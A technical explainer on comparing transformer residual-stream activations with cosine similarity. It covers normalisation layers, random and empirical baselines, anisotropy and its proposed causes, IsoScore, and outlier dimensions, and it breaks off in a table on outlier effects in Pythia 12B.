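# Cosine similarity and the geometry of residual-stream activations across related inputs

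## What is measured when two activations are compared?

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. Researchers use it to compare the vectors that a language model computes as it processes text. A transformer language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, which is a list of several thousand numbers in a medium-sized model. It revises each vector layer by layer and uses the final version to compute a probability for every possible next token. If two sentences with the same meaning produce vectors separated by a small angle, that is some evidence that the model represents their shared meaning. The strength of that evidence depends on the score that unrelated sentences would get, which is harder to establish.

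### The residual stream

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual account of these vectors. A transformer keeps one vector for each token position, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the token's embedding (the vector the model looks up for that token at the start) and the outputs of all the layers so far.

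A layer, or block, has two parts. Attention brings in information from other token positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small neural network, works on each position by itself. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the updates for the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models in a form equivalent to this:

h′ₗ = hₗ + Attention(Norm(hₗ))

hₗ₊₁ = h′ₗ + MLP(Norm(h′ₗ))

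Here hₗ is the stream as it enters block l, and h′ₗ is the stream halfway through the block. After the last block the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score for each token in the vocabulary.

An activation is the residual-stream vector for one input at one layer and one token position. In Llama 3 8B, it has 4,096 coordinates. The model has 32 blocks, so a ten-token sentence yields 330 activations even if we count only the embeddings and the stream after each block.

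These 330 vectors do not all depend on the same text. In a decoder-only model, which includes nearly all current chat models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activation at the fifth token depends only on the first five. If two sentences open with the same word, their activations at that word are identical, with a cosine similarity of exactly 1, whatever follows. Only the activation at the last token can reflect the whole text. BERT, an older encoder model, attends in both directions, so the activation at any token can reflect the whole text.

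Each block adds its output to the residual stream, but the computation as a whole is non-linear. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that if a vector v is added to the stream at one layer, the stream at later layers does not change by v, or by any simple function of v, because every later block responds non-linearly to its new input. An angle between two activations therefore applies only to the layer where it was measured. The update equations allow two activations that are 10° apart after block 12 to be 5° or 40° apart after block 20.

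### What each block receives

The function Norm in the equations is a normalisation layer. Most current models use RMSNorm, which Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, write as

Norm(x) = g ⊙ x / RMS(x), with RMS(x) = ‖x‖ / √d

where ‖x‖ is the length of x, d is the number of coordinates, and g is the gain, a learned multiplier for each coordinate. Before the gain, as *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) shows, the operation is exactly a projection onto a sphere of radius √d: it keeps the direction and replaces the length.

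LayerNorm, the older variant, first subtracts the mean of the d coordinates from each coordinate. In practice, this changes the activation little. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, ran a million Wikipedia tokens through seven models and measured the angle between each activation and the all-ones vector, the direction that the subtraction removes. The average angle was within about 1.3° of 90° in six of the models and was 101° in the seventh, GPT-2 XL.

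Doubling the length of an activation would leave the next block's input unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that guards against division by zero. The same holds for the final prediction. Patrawala and colleagues describe the attention and MLP parts as insensitive to the norm of the stream, and this is the main architectural reason for comparing directions.

Length still matters, though. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, points out that this design normalises only the copy of the stream that each block receives, not the stream itself. The block adds its output to the unnormalised stream, so a given output turns a long vector less than a short one. Since norms tend to grow with depth, this matters more in later layers.

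The gain also stretches some coordinates more than others, so the copy points in a different direction from the original. In Llama 3 8B, Gupta and colleagues found an average angle of about 20° between an activation and the copy that goes to attention, and about 25° for the copy that goes to the MLP. In GPT-Neo 1.3B the angles were around 50°. Unequal stretching also changes the angles between activations, which a uniform rotation would not do. According to *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026), the rescaling hardly affects the pattern of similarities, while the gain tends to shrink the component that all activations share, which can lower the cosine of every pair.

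In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) compared raw and normalised activations from GPT-2. They trained probes, linear maps fitted so that distances between words match distances in the sentence's grammatical tree, and measured the share of tree links that each probe recovered. The best probe scored 0.7755 on raw activations and 0.7741 on normalised ones. This suggests that the rescaling makes little difference in practice. It is weaker evidence about the gain, because a trained probe, unlike plain cosine similarity, can undo a fixed stretching of the coordinates.

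Some models place the normalisation elsewhere. BERT normalises the stream itself after each addition, which keeps its length bounded. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 normalise each block's output as well as its input, according to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025). *Peri-LN* (2025) groups OLMo 2 with Gemma 2, but Patrawala and colleagues say OLMo 2 normalises only each block's output. If Patrawala and colleagues are right, OLMo 2's blocks receive the stream at its raw length, which weakens the argument for looking only at directions in that model.

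### Angle, length and distance

The dot product of two vectors x and y is the sum of the products of their coordinates, x·y = x₁y₁ + … + x_d y_d. The norm of a vector is its Euclidean length, ‖x‖ = √(x·x). Cosine similarity divides out the lengths:

cos θ = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

where θ is the angle between the vectors. The Euclidean distance is the length of the difference, ‖x − y‖. Multiplying out (x − y)·(x − y) and substituting the cosine for the dot product links the two measures:

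‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2 ‖x‖ ‖y‖ cos θ

Of the vectors y = (6, 8) and z = (4, 3), the nearer to x = (3, 4) is y by cosine similarity but z by Euclidean distance. The norms of x, y and z are 5, 10 and 5. The dot product of x and y is 50, so their cosine is 50/(5 × 10) = 1, which means they point the same way. Their squared distance is 25 + 100 − 100 = 25, so they are 5 apart. The dot product of x and z is 24, so their cosine is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. Their squared distance is 25 + 25 − 48 = 2, so they are about 1.4 apart.

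Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance disagree only because vectors differ in length. If every vector has length r, then ‖x − y‖² = 2r²(1 − cos θ), and the two measures rank all pairs in the same order. Activation lengths vary widely in practice. Gupta and colleagues report an average norm of about 12 for Llama 3 8B and a maximum of 549, so a few tokens can dominate an average of raw distances.

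For cosines near 1, a small difference in cosine can also mean a large relative difference in angle. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8°, while 0.96 corresponds to about 16°, twice as large. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to 60°.

Rotating the whole space leaves every cosine unchanged. This suits the residual stream, because Elhage and colleagues observe that, leaving normalisation aside, one could rotate it and every matrix that interacts with it without altering the model's behaviour. Shifting the space can change cosines, because cosine similarity measures angles from the origin. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have cosine 0. Adding 10 to every coordinate gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), which have cosine 0.995, although the distance between them is still √2. A trained model's activations are not guaranteed to be centred on the origin.

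### What random directions would give

The standard baseline for a cosine similarity is the cosine between two random directions. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) derives its mean and standard deviation. If two independent random unit vectors in d dimensions are rotated together until one lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the other. The distribution of that coordinate is symmetric about 0, so its mean is 0. The squares of the d coordinates sum to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each averages 1/d, and the standard deviation of the cosine is 1/√d.

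*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the distribution of the cosine z between two random directions in d dimensions. Its density is proportional to (1 − z²) raised to the power (d − 3)/2. The standard deviation is 0.036 when d = 768, the width of BERT-base and the smallest GPT-2. It is about 0.016 when d = 4,096, the width of Llama 3 8B, which is less than one degree either side of a right angle. A cosine of 0.1 in Llama 3 8B would therefore be more than six standard deviations above zero, the mean for random directions.

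Random vectors are the wrong baseline for trained models, whose vectors do not spread evenly over all directions. Patrawala and colleagues studied what each layer of Llama 3.1 8B adds to the residual stream, and found that the contributions of neighbouring layers often partly cancel each other. If directions were random, a cosine of −0.1 between two contributions would be six standard deviations from the mean. To measure the actual spread without any dependence within a token, they paired contributions of neighbouring layers taken from different tokens of real text. The mean cosine stayed close to 0, but the standard deviation was 0.033, about twice the theoretical value, which puts −0.1 only three standard deviations away. The spread is wider because 500 to 800 directions carry 80% of the variation in a layer's contributions. Random vectors would show the same spread in roughly 940 dimensions,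 rather than the model's 4,096.

The random-direction baseline is even less suitable for whole activations, because their average cosine may not be near 0. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026), citing measurements from 2019, reports that two random token vectors from the same layer often score above 0.5. In 4,096 dimensions, 0.5 is 32 standard deviations above the mean for random directions, so a significance test using that baseline would indicate a relation between almost any two sentences.

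A better comparison is the baseline similarity, the average cosine of randomly paired activations at the same layer, which has to be measured each time. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026), a study of paraphrases and of sentences with matching syntax, reports a similarity of 0 at every layer for its randomly paired sentences.

### Related inputs, and what to report about them

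Researchers choose pairs of inputs that share one property and differ in another. They may use the same word in different senses, such as "bank" for the side of a river and "bank" for a place that keeps money. They may also use paraphrases, which have the same meaning but different wording, or translations, which may share almost no tokens. In a minimal pair, two sentences are identical except for a single word or grammatical feature.

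The significance of a high cosine depends on how the inputs are related. It is almost inevitable for a minimal pair, where the small remaining difference is more informative. Between a sentence and its translation, a high cosine is harder to attribute to shared wording. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) applies this reasoning to single words by comparing twelve pairs of near-synonyms chosen to look different, so that shared spelling cannot produce the similarity.

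Xiang built a graded set of prompts from twenty short scenes. Each scene has a base prompt and four variants: one with a single content word changed, a paraphrase, a rewrite in newswire style, and a translation. A second set, drawn from public corpora, includes pairs of unrelated sentences as the largest possible difference. Both prompts in a pair are followed by the same human-written passage, and Xiang compares the activations along that passage. Because the tokens at the compared positions are identical, any difference between the two activations must come from the prompt. Most studies lack this control and compare the inputs directly, which leaves the analyst several choices that can change the score by more than the effect being studied.

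"Layer 8" is ambiguous because the residual stream can change more than once within a block. Vigneaux and colleagues count every point at which the stream has changed, which gives 26 checkpoints for GPT-2's 12 blocks. GPT-J has 28 blocks but only 29 checkpoints, because its attention and MLP write to the stream at the same time. In both GPT-2 and BERT-base, grammar was easiest to recover at checkpoint 16, between the attention and the MLP of the eighth block, which a list with one entry per block would omit. An analyst also has to say whether the vectors are raw or normalised.

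**Position and pooling.** Each layer produces one activation per token, and two texts seldom have the same number of tokens. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) describes two common ways to get one vector per text, which are taking the last token's vector or averaging the vectors of all tokens (mean pooling). *LinguaMap* (2026) mean-pools whole prompts in English and another language and computes the cosine between them at every layer. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* averages or concatenates the vectors of the last three tokens. A single word may also span several tokens. For its BERT comparison, *From Associations to Activations* (2026) puts each word into the same fixed prompt and averages the vectors of the word's tokens.

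These choices affect the measured similarity. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* reports that, during debugging, pooling over all tokens produced a cosine of about 1.000 in decoder models for practically any two words, including random pairs. One early token had such a large activation that it dominated the average. The paper's later measurements leave out the first position.

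Every baseline, and every mean vector that an analyst subtracts, depends on the sample of text used to compute it. Wikipedia sentences, computer code and chat transcripts may produce different average activations, so readers can interpret a corrected score only if they know which sample the correction used. The description should also include the sample's size and typical text length, because mean-pooled vectors of longer texts are closer together regardless of topic.

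## Why do unrelated inputs point in similar directions?

In many transformer language models, the angle between the activations of two unrelated words is well below 90°. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured this in two transformers, GPT-2 and BERT, and in ELMo, an older recurrent network. At each layer, Ethayarajh drew 1,000 word occurrences at random from a benchmark of short sentences and averaged the cosine similarity between occurrences from different contexts.

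In the 12-layer GPT-2, this baseline similarity was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to nearly 1 in the last layer. BERT and ELMo also tended to have higher baselines in higher layers, although BERT's peaked in the second-to-last layer. The one clear exception was ELMo's input layer, which builds each word's vector from its letters alone.

The same cosine score indicates less similarity in a layer with a higher baseline. Ethayarajh gives the example of a layer where random pairs average 0.99. Two activations with a cosine of 0.95 in that layer are less alike than the average random pair, but in a layer with a baseline of 0 they would count as nearly identical.

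*Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) repeated the measurement on larger models, using the first 100 tokens of 50 web texts. The average cosine in the residual stream was substantial in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), and much lower, though still above zero, in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2. The sample is small, but it shows that a baseline from one decoder-only model can be badly wrong for another.

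### A shared mean plus noise

A simple model accounts for most of these numbers. Suppose that every activation at a given layer is the sum of two parts:

x = m + e

Here m is the mean vector, which is the same for every input, and e is the deviation, which differs from input to input and averages zero. For two independently drawn activations x and x′, the dot product is

x·x′ = ‖m‖² + m·e′ + m·e + e·e′

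The last three terms average zero, so the average dot product is ‖m‖². The average squared length of an activation is ‖m‖² + s², where s² is the average of ‖e‖². If the activations have similar lengths, dividing the first quantity by the second gives

baseline similarity ≈ ‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + s²)

The baseline cosine similarity is therefore roughly the fraction of the activations' squared length that comes from their mean. In the middle layers of GPT-2, a baseline of 0.6 means that about 60% of the squared length is common to all inputs and the rest varies between them.

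Activations with a baseline of 0.6 occupy quite a wide cone, although Ethayarajh describes activations with a high baseline as occupying a "narrow cone". Two random activations lie about 53° apart, and each lies about 39° from the mean, because the cosine of the angle to the mean is √0.6. At a baseline of 0.99, that angle is only about 6°.

The approximation fails if a few activations are much longer than the rest. We can avoid this problem by first scaling every activation to length 1. The baseline similarity of independent pairs then exactly equals the squared length of the average scaled vector, so the baseline can be high only if the directions have a non-zero average.

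The shared part also narrows the range of cosine similarities. If the deviations are at right angles to the mean and have cosine c with each other, the activations have a cosine of about b + (1 − b)c, where b is the baseline for unrelated pairs. With b = 0.6, a pair whose deviations have a cosine of 0.5 scores 0.8. With b = 0.99, the same pair scores 0.995, which is hard to distinguish from the baseline.

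Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, give figures we can put into this formula. They averaged the activations for each of the 1,000 most frequent tokens in a web corpus over all its occurrences, then measured how far the centre of these averages lies from the origin and how far the averages lie from their centre. The last column below is the baseline that the mean-plus-noise model implies, 1/(1 + ratio²).

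| Model | Layer | Length of the mean | Average distance from the mean | Ratio | Implied baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 1.12 | 0.44 |
| GPT-2 | 4 | 47.8 | 38.3 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 67.0 | 53.7 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 | 11 | 166.3 | 78.6 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 379.1 | 114.8 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0 | 25.5 | 78.3 | 3.07 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 6 | 50.2 | 54.8 | 1.09 | 0.46 |
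| Gemma-2 2B | 14 | 114.5 | 72.3 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 20 | 185.3 | 139.0 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 26 | 424.3 | 280.6 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

The 0.61 for GPT-2's middle layers is very close to Ethayarajh's 0.6, but the agreement is probably partly luck. Averaging over a token's occurrences removes variation from context, so the true baseline for single activations should be somewhat lower. The pattern across layers is more reliable. Gemma-2 starts with a small shared component, and its implied baseline stays around 0.65 to 0.75 from the middle of the network onwards, without GPT-2's jump at the end.

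Cosine similarity jumps in GPT-2 because the mean activation moves away from the origin faster than the activations spread out. Between layers 8 and 12, the length of the mean grows more than fivefold, while the average distance from the mean roughly doubles. The angles between activations therefore shrink even though the activations move further apart.

It is less clear what the mean contains. Jorgensen and colleagues averaged GPT-2 XL's activations separately over fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories, then found the vocabulary items that best matched each average. At layer 29, the top five were the same for all three: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After they subtracted the mean activation over general web text, the top matches reflected each genre, including "enchanted" for fantasy, "interstellar" for science fiction and "victorious" for sports. However,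 some of what the three averages share may be specific to stories, since GPT-3.5 wrote all three sets from the same short instruction.

The shared component in the residual stream may also build up from weaker shared components in the layer outputs. In the GPT-2 models, Jorgensen and colleagues found a lower average cosine among the outputs of attention layers than among activations in the stream. The stream is a sum of such outputs, and shared parts accumulate in a sum faster than unrelated parts do. Suppose that 24 outputs have the same shared vector, which makes up 10% of the squared length of each, and that their deviations are unrelated. The shared part then makes up 73% of the squared length of the sum. Real outputs are less regular (Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other), so this calculation shows only that a weak shared component in the outputs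 can produce a strong one in the stream.

### Off-centre or uneven?

Many papers call a layer with a high average cosine anisotropic. *IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) argues that average cosine is the wrong test. By the mathematical definition, a cloud of points is isotropic if its variance is the same in every direction, wherever its centre lies. A perfectly round cloud stays isotropic as it moves away from the origin, but its average cosine approaches 1.

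Their alternative, IsoScore, measures only how evenly the variance is spread. The procedure finds the principal components of the cloud, which are the perpendicular directions ordered by how much the points vary along them. It then compares the n variances λ₁, …, λₙ with a list of n equal values. The published definition has several normalising steps, but the algebra simplifies to

k = (λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²)

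IsoScore = (k − 1) / (n − 1)

The quantity k is an effective number of directions. If the variance is equal in five directions and zero in four others, then k = 5 and IsoScore is 4/8 = 0.5. A score of 1 means the cloud varies equally in all directions, and a score of 0 means it varies along a single line.

Average cosine and IsoScore disagree about the four points (11, 0), (9, 0), (10, 1) and (10, −1). The points vary equally along both axes around their mean of (10, 0), so their IsoScore is exactly 1, which means they are perfectly isotropic. But the cosines of the six pairs range from 0.98 to 1 and average 0.993, which makes the points almost as anisotropic as possible by that measure.

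The opposite disagreement is just as easy to produce. Rudman and colleagues use a cloud of points centred on the origin, with a variance of 75 along one axis and 1 along the other. Its average cosine is 0 because each direction is as likely as its opposite, but its effective number of directions is only 1.03, so its IsoScore is about 0.03.

The cloud's offset from the origin sets the average cosine of random pairs, and its unevenness sets how widely the cosines scatter. For a cloud centred on the origin, their standard deviation is about 1/√k, where k is the effective number of dimensions, instead of the 1/√n of random directions in n dimensions. Patrawala and colleagues' figure of roughly 940 dimensions is an effective number of this kind.

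Rudman and colleagues applied IsoScore to GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT, and all four scored below 0.18. In 768 dimensions, 0.18 corresponds to about 139 effective directions. GPT and GPT-2 scored close to zero, so nearly all their variance lay along very few directions, which suggests that a handful of outlier dimensions dominate the result. IsoScore did not fall significantly with depth, whereas earlier studies based on average cosine had concluded that later layers are less isotropic. Both findings can be true under the mean-plus-noise model, because the centre of the cloud of activations can move outwards, as it does in GPT-2's last layers, without the cloud changing shape.

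They also obtained lower average cosines than earlier papers and suggested sampling noise as the reason, since they used 250,000 pairs and Ethayarajh used only about a thousand samples. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain a large gap, because a cosine's standard deviation is at most 1, so the average of 1,000 independent pairs has a standard error of at most about 0.03. The studies also used different texts, which more plausibly explains the difference.

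The objection is right about the word "isotropy". Subtracting the mean brings the average cosine close to 0 however the activations are distributed, so a low average cosine after that step is not evidence that a model uses its dimensions evenly. But an analyst still needs the baseline similarity to judge whether 0.8 is a high score for two sentences, and IsoScore doesn't provide it.

### Token frequency and self-attention

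The oldest explanation is based on rare tokens. During training, a language model learns to raise the score of the token that comes next and lower the scores of all the others. A rare token is almost never the next one, so training keeps pushing its vector in much the same direction. Gao and colleagues in 2019, and Biś and colleagues in 2021, argued that this makes a model's representations drift together, away from the origin.

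Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, doubt that this is the whole cause, partly because it is unclear why a drift in the vocabulary vectors should carry over to deeper layers. They tested models that read characters or bytes instead of word pieces, which should make rare vocabulary items less of a problem. All of these models had a clearly raised average cosine in at least one layer, and those that both read and predict characters or bytes seemed to have even higher values. This weakens the rare-token explanation but doesn't rule it out, since some bytes are also far rarer than others.

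Transformers trained on sound, and some trained on images, gave similar results. In three families of speech models, every layer had an average cosine of at least 0.2. Most vision transformers had raised values in some layers, but ViT's were low throughout and MiT's were close to zero. Most image models based on convolutions, an older design that combines neighbouring pixels, also had values near zero. Language statistics cannot explain a high baseline in a speech model, so something about transformers or their training seems to contribute.

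Godey and colleagues looked for a cause in the architecture by feeding random embeddings to a single untrained transformer block, with weights randomly initialized as in BERT. To imitate a drift, they added the same vector to every embedding and varied its length. The average cosine similarity was always slightly higher among the outputs than among the inputs, even with no added vector.

One possible reason is that attention takes a weighted average of vectors from many positions, so unrelated deviations partly cancel while the shared part remains. In the mean-plus-noise model, an equal average over ten positions cuts the noise term s² to a tenth and raises the baseline cosine similarity from 0.1 to 0.53. The effect on the residual stream is smaller because the block adds this average to the existing stream.

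Godey and colleagues propose a different link, through the sharpness of attention. Attention is sharp when most of it goes to a few tokens. An attention head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each token it can attend to, and the dot products of the query with the keys determine how much attention each token gets. In the untrained block, lengthening the added vector made attention sharper. In checkpoints saved during BERT training, the average query and average key of nearly every head gradually came to point in the same or opposite directions, while attention became sharper overall. Godey and colleagues suggest that a shared direction helps a model form sharp patterns, and that training therefore favours it.

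This argument has a gap, because alignment between the average query and the average key cannot by itself sharpen attention. For a given query, the dot product between the two averages adds the same amount to every token's attention score, and the softmax function, which turns these scores into attention weights, gives the same weights when every score rises equally. A large average query can still sharpen attention, because it magnifies the differences between individual keys along its direction. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown correlations, not causes, and have not proved that sharp attention requires anisotropy.

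They also tested whether the average cosine correlates with the length of the mean vector across layers. They found no significant correlation for GPT-2 and several other models, and concluded that a drift of the representations does not always explain anisotropy. The mean-plus-noise model may explain the result more simply, because its baseline depends on the length of the mean relative to the spread. Adler and colleagues measured that the length of the mean in GPT-2 grows from 34.8 at layer 1 to 58.9 at layer 7, but the spread grows almost proportionally, so the ratio hardly changes. A longer mean therefore need not raise the baseline, and the missing correlation is weak evidence against a shared offset.

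The baseline cosine similarity between unrelated inputs can be above zero even without self-attention. It was above zero in ELMo's recurrent layers, and Ethayarajh suggested that this might be a by-product of representing words in context.

### Learning dynamics and classification

*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan et al., 2026) also examines token frequency, but looks at how embeddings move during training. It uses checkpoints saved after the initial warm-up to measure how far each token's embedding strayed from its average position. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 decoder models, frequent tokens strayed less, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance. Frequent tokens receive many updates, and their embeddings settle early and then barely move.

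The pattern was much weaker in EuroBERT, an encoder. The correlation was about −0.2 in the smaller version and 0.1 in the larger one. Bernas and colleagues regard EuroBERT as a weaker case of the same effect and point to its balanced multilingual training data and different training task. That may be right, but the positive correlation in the larger version gives little support to a general law.

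Their theory treats embeddings as points near a curved surface. If the sampled points cluster tightly around a centre, little of the curvature is visible, so the surface looks flat and low-dimensional. According to the theory, training then amplifies movement along the surface more than movement away from it. To test this, they estimated the surface's main directions from activations during training. These directions captured unusually large gradients, which determine how training changes the model, and a larger share of the gradients' unevenness than an equal number of perpendicular directions. This is evidence about why variance concentrates in a few directions, but it does not explain why the centre of the cloud lies far from the origin, which raises the baseline cosine similarity.

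In Pythia models of three sizes, Adler and colleagues replaced each head's attention with its average over a corpus, so that it depended only on which tokens were present and not on the particular context. This left prediction loss unchanged early in training and increased it only later. Corpus statistics therefore seem to govern attention at first, which fits an explanation based on token frequency, though the experiment did not measure how the baseline develops.

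Another explanation is the model's task. Bernas and colleagues cite Mickus and colleagues (2024), who argue that an isotropic space is not always compatible with clusters or with linear classification. Predicting the next token is a classification task with one class per vocabulary item and a linear map at the end. If activations form tight clusters around ten centres, nearly all the variation lies within nine directions, which is extremely uneven in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A real vocabulary has far more than ten items, so the argument gives a reason to expect some unevenness but doesn't determine how much.

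Next-token prediction could also favour a shared offset. If every final activation contains the same vector, that vector adds a fixed amount to a given token's score whatever the text, apart from the effect of the final normalisation. A model could use this to favour common tokens such as "the" by default, and encode what is specific to the context in the deviations from the shared vector. This conjecture would connect token frequency to the large mean in GPT-2's last layer, but it explains little about the middle layers.

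### Is a high baseline inherent to transformers?

Machina and Mercer (2024) contradict Godey and colleagues in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*. They report that the larger Pythia models have isotropic embedding spaces. These models use ordinary self-attention and next-token training, so neither can make anisotropy unavoidable.

The two papers' findings are more compatible than their titles suggest. Godey and colleagues report exceptions among vision transformers, and in the abstract of the published version they write only that anisotropy "might actually be inherent". Their evidence suggests that transformers of many kinds usually develop a shared direction, and that an untrained block already has a slight tendency to produce one. Machina and Mercer refute the stronger claim that every transformer must develop a shared direction. The two groups disagree about how much the architecture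 determines and how much training can undo.

The papers also emphasise different parts of the model. Machina and Mercer trace the isotropy of the large Pythia models to the final LayerNorm, which training adjusts towards isotropy, whereas Godey and colleagues average cosines over pairs of hidden representations at every layer. Pythia's design closely follows that of GPT-NeoX, in which Jorgensen and colleagues found a substantial baseline in the residual stream. A model could therefore have a high baseline through most of its layers and still produce isotropic vectors after the final LayerNorm.

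## How can a few coordinates or tokens decide the score?

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so we can check how much each coordinate adds to a score. For activations x and y,

cos θ = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_d, with cᵢ = xᵢyᵢ / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) averaged each of these terms over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia articles. It covered GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, using versions with 12 layers and 768 coordinates. The average terms in a layer add up to its baseline similarity. If all coordinates contributed equally, each would supply about 0.13% of the baseline. In XLNet's layers 10 and 11, a single coordinate supplied 99.0% and 99.6%, respectively.

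In the mean-plus-noise model, the average of xᵢyᵢ over independent pairs is mᵢ², the squared i-th coordinate of the mean vector. A coordinate that supplies most of the baseline therefore accounts for most of the mean vector's length. Coordinate 667 in XLNet's last layer has a mean of 180, while the other coordinates average −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77, so its squared mean is about 70 times the sum of the other coordinates' squared means.

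Timkey and van Schijndel call these coordinates rogue dimensions, though most later papers call them outlier dimensions. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five largest contributors from each layer, the baseline never exceeded 0.25 in any layer of any model. They concluded that anisotropy, meaning a high average cosine, comes from a few coordinates rather than the whole space.

That conclusion depends on the choice of axes, because a rotation can always put the entire mean vector on one axis without changing any cosine. A high baseline therefore always comes largely from one direction. In these models, that direction lies surprisingly close to a few of the model's own axes.

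Newer models can have even higher baselines. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports average cosines above 0.85 at mid-depth in every model tested from the BLOOM, OPT, Qwen3, SmolLM3 and XGLM families. In some layers of OPT and Qwen3, the average is 0.99 or more. A high average alone does not show whether a few coordinates are responsible.

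### Raising the scores or reordering the pairs

A large coordinate that hardly varies raises every score, while one that varies a lot can change which pairs look similar. Take x = (1, 0), y = (0.8, 0.6) and z = (0, 1). The cosine is 0.8 for x and y, 0.6 for y and z, and 0 for x and z. If we give all three vectors a third coordinate of 7, the cosines become 0.996, 0.992 and 0.98. The pairs stay in the same order, but the range of scores shrinks from 0.8 to 0.016.

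Now suppose the third coordinate is 7 for x and z but −7 for y. The cosines become −0.964, −0.968 and 0.98, so x and z, which were at right angles, are now the most similar pair. This can happen even if the coordinate averages zero and adds nothing to the baseline.

To tell these effects apart, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the coordinate that contributed most and recomputed the cosine for every pair. They then calculated r², the squared correlation between the old and new scores. It measures how much of the variation in the original scores the remaining coordinates explain, from almost none near 0 to almost all near 1.

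| Model | Layer | Baseline similarity | Share from top coordinate | r² after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 0.967 |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 0.819 |
| BERT | 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.046 |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 0.566 |
| XLNet | 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 |
| XLNet | 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 0.028 |

The top coordinate in GPT-2's layer 11 supplies over a quarter of the baseline, but removing it barely changes how the scores vary, so it mostly just raises them. In BERT's layer 11 and XLNet's layer 12, the other 767 coordinates explain less than 5% of the variation, so ranking pairs by cosine is close to ranking them by one coordinate.

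Removing only one coordinate can also understate how much a few coordinates affect the score. In GPT-2's last layer, r² fell from 0.819 with one coordinate removed to 0.232 with three. (The published values for three and five removed coordinates are identical to three decimals in every layer of all four transformers, so one set may be a copying error.) Euclidean distance can also depend on a few coordinates. In GPT-2's layer 9, distances computed without the three most variable coordinates explained only 0.2% of the variation in the original distances.

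The values of these coordinates depended strongly on whether a token was a full stop or came first in the text. A high cosine may therefore reflect punctuation or position more than meaning. In the late layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, two occurrences of the same word had no higher cosine similarity than two random tokens until Timkey and van Schijndel removed five coordinates. Standardisation, which rescales the coordinates, also brought the scores closer to human judgements of word similarity.

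### Do outlier dimensions affect predictions?

Timkey and van Schijndel also tested whether the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity dominate the model's predictions. In the last four layers of each model, they set one coordinate at a time to zero and measured the change in the predicted probabilities with KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity changed the predictions very little. The mismatch between a coordinate's effect on cosine similarity and its effect on predictions was milder in BERT's last layer.

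A large coordinate can have little effect on the output if its entries in the unembedding matrix are nearly equal for all tokens. It then adds about the same amount to every token's logit, which barely changes the probabilities. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed each coordinate through the gain and bias of a normalisation layer, which had already used that coordinate to compute the scale of the vector. They therefore measured its direct effect, but not its effect on the size of the other coordinates.

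Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, found much larger effects in most of the newer models they tested. They had each of eight models predict the next token after 50,000 passages of 100 words. They counted a last-layer coordinate as an outlier dimension if its median value across passages was among the most extreme 1% of all values in that layer. Then they either set all the outlier dimensions to zero at once or kept only those.

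| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy without them | Accuracy with only them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% |
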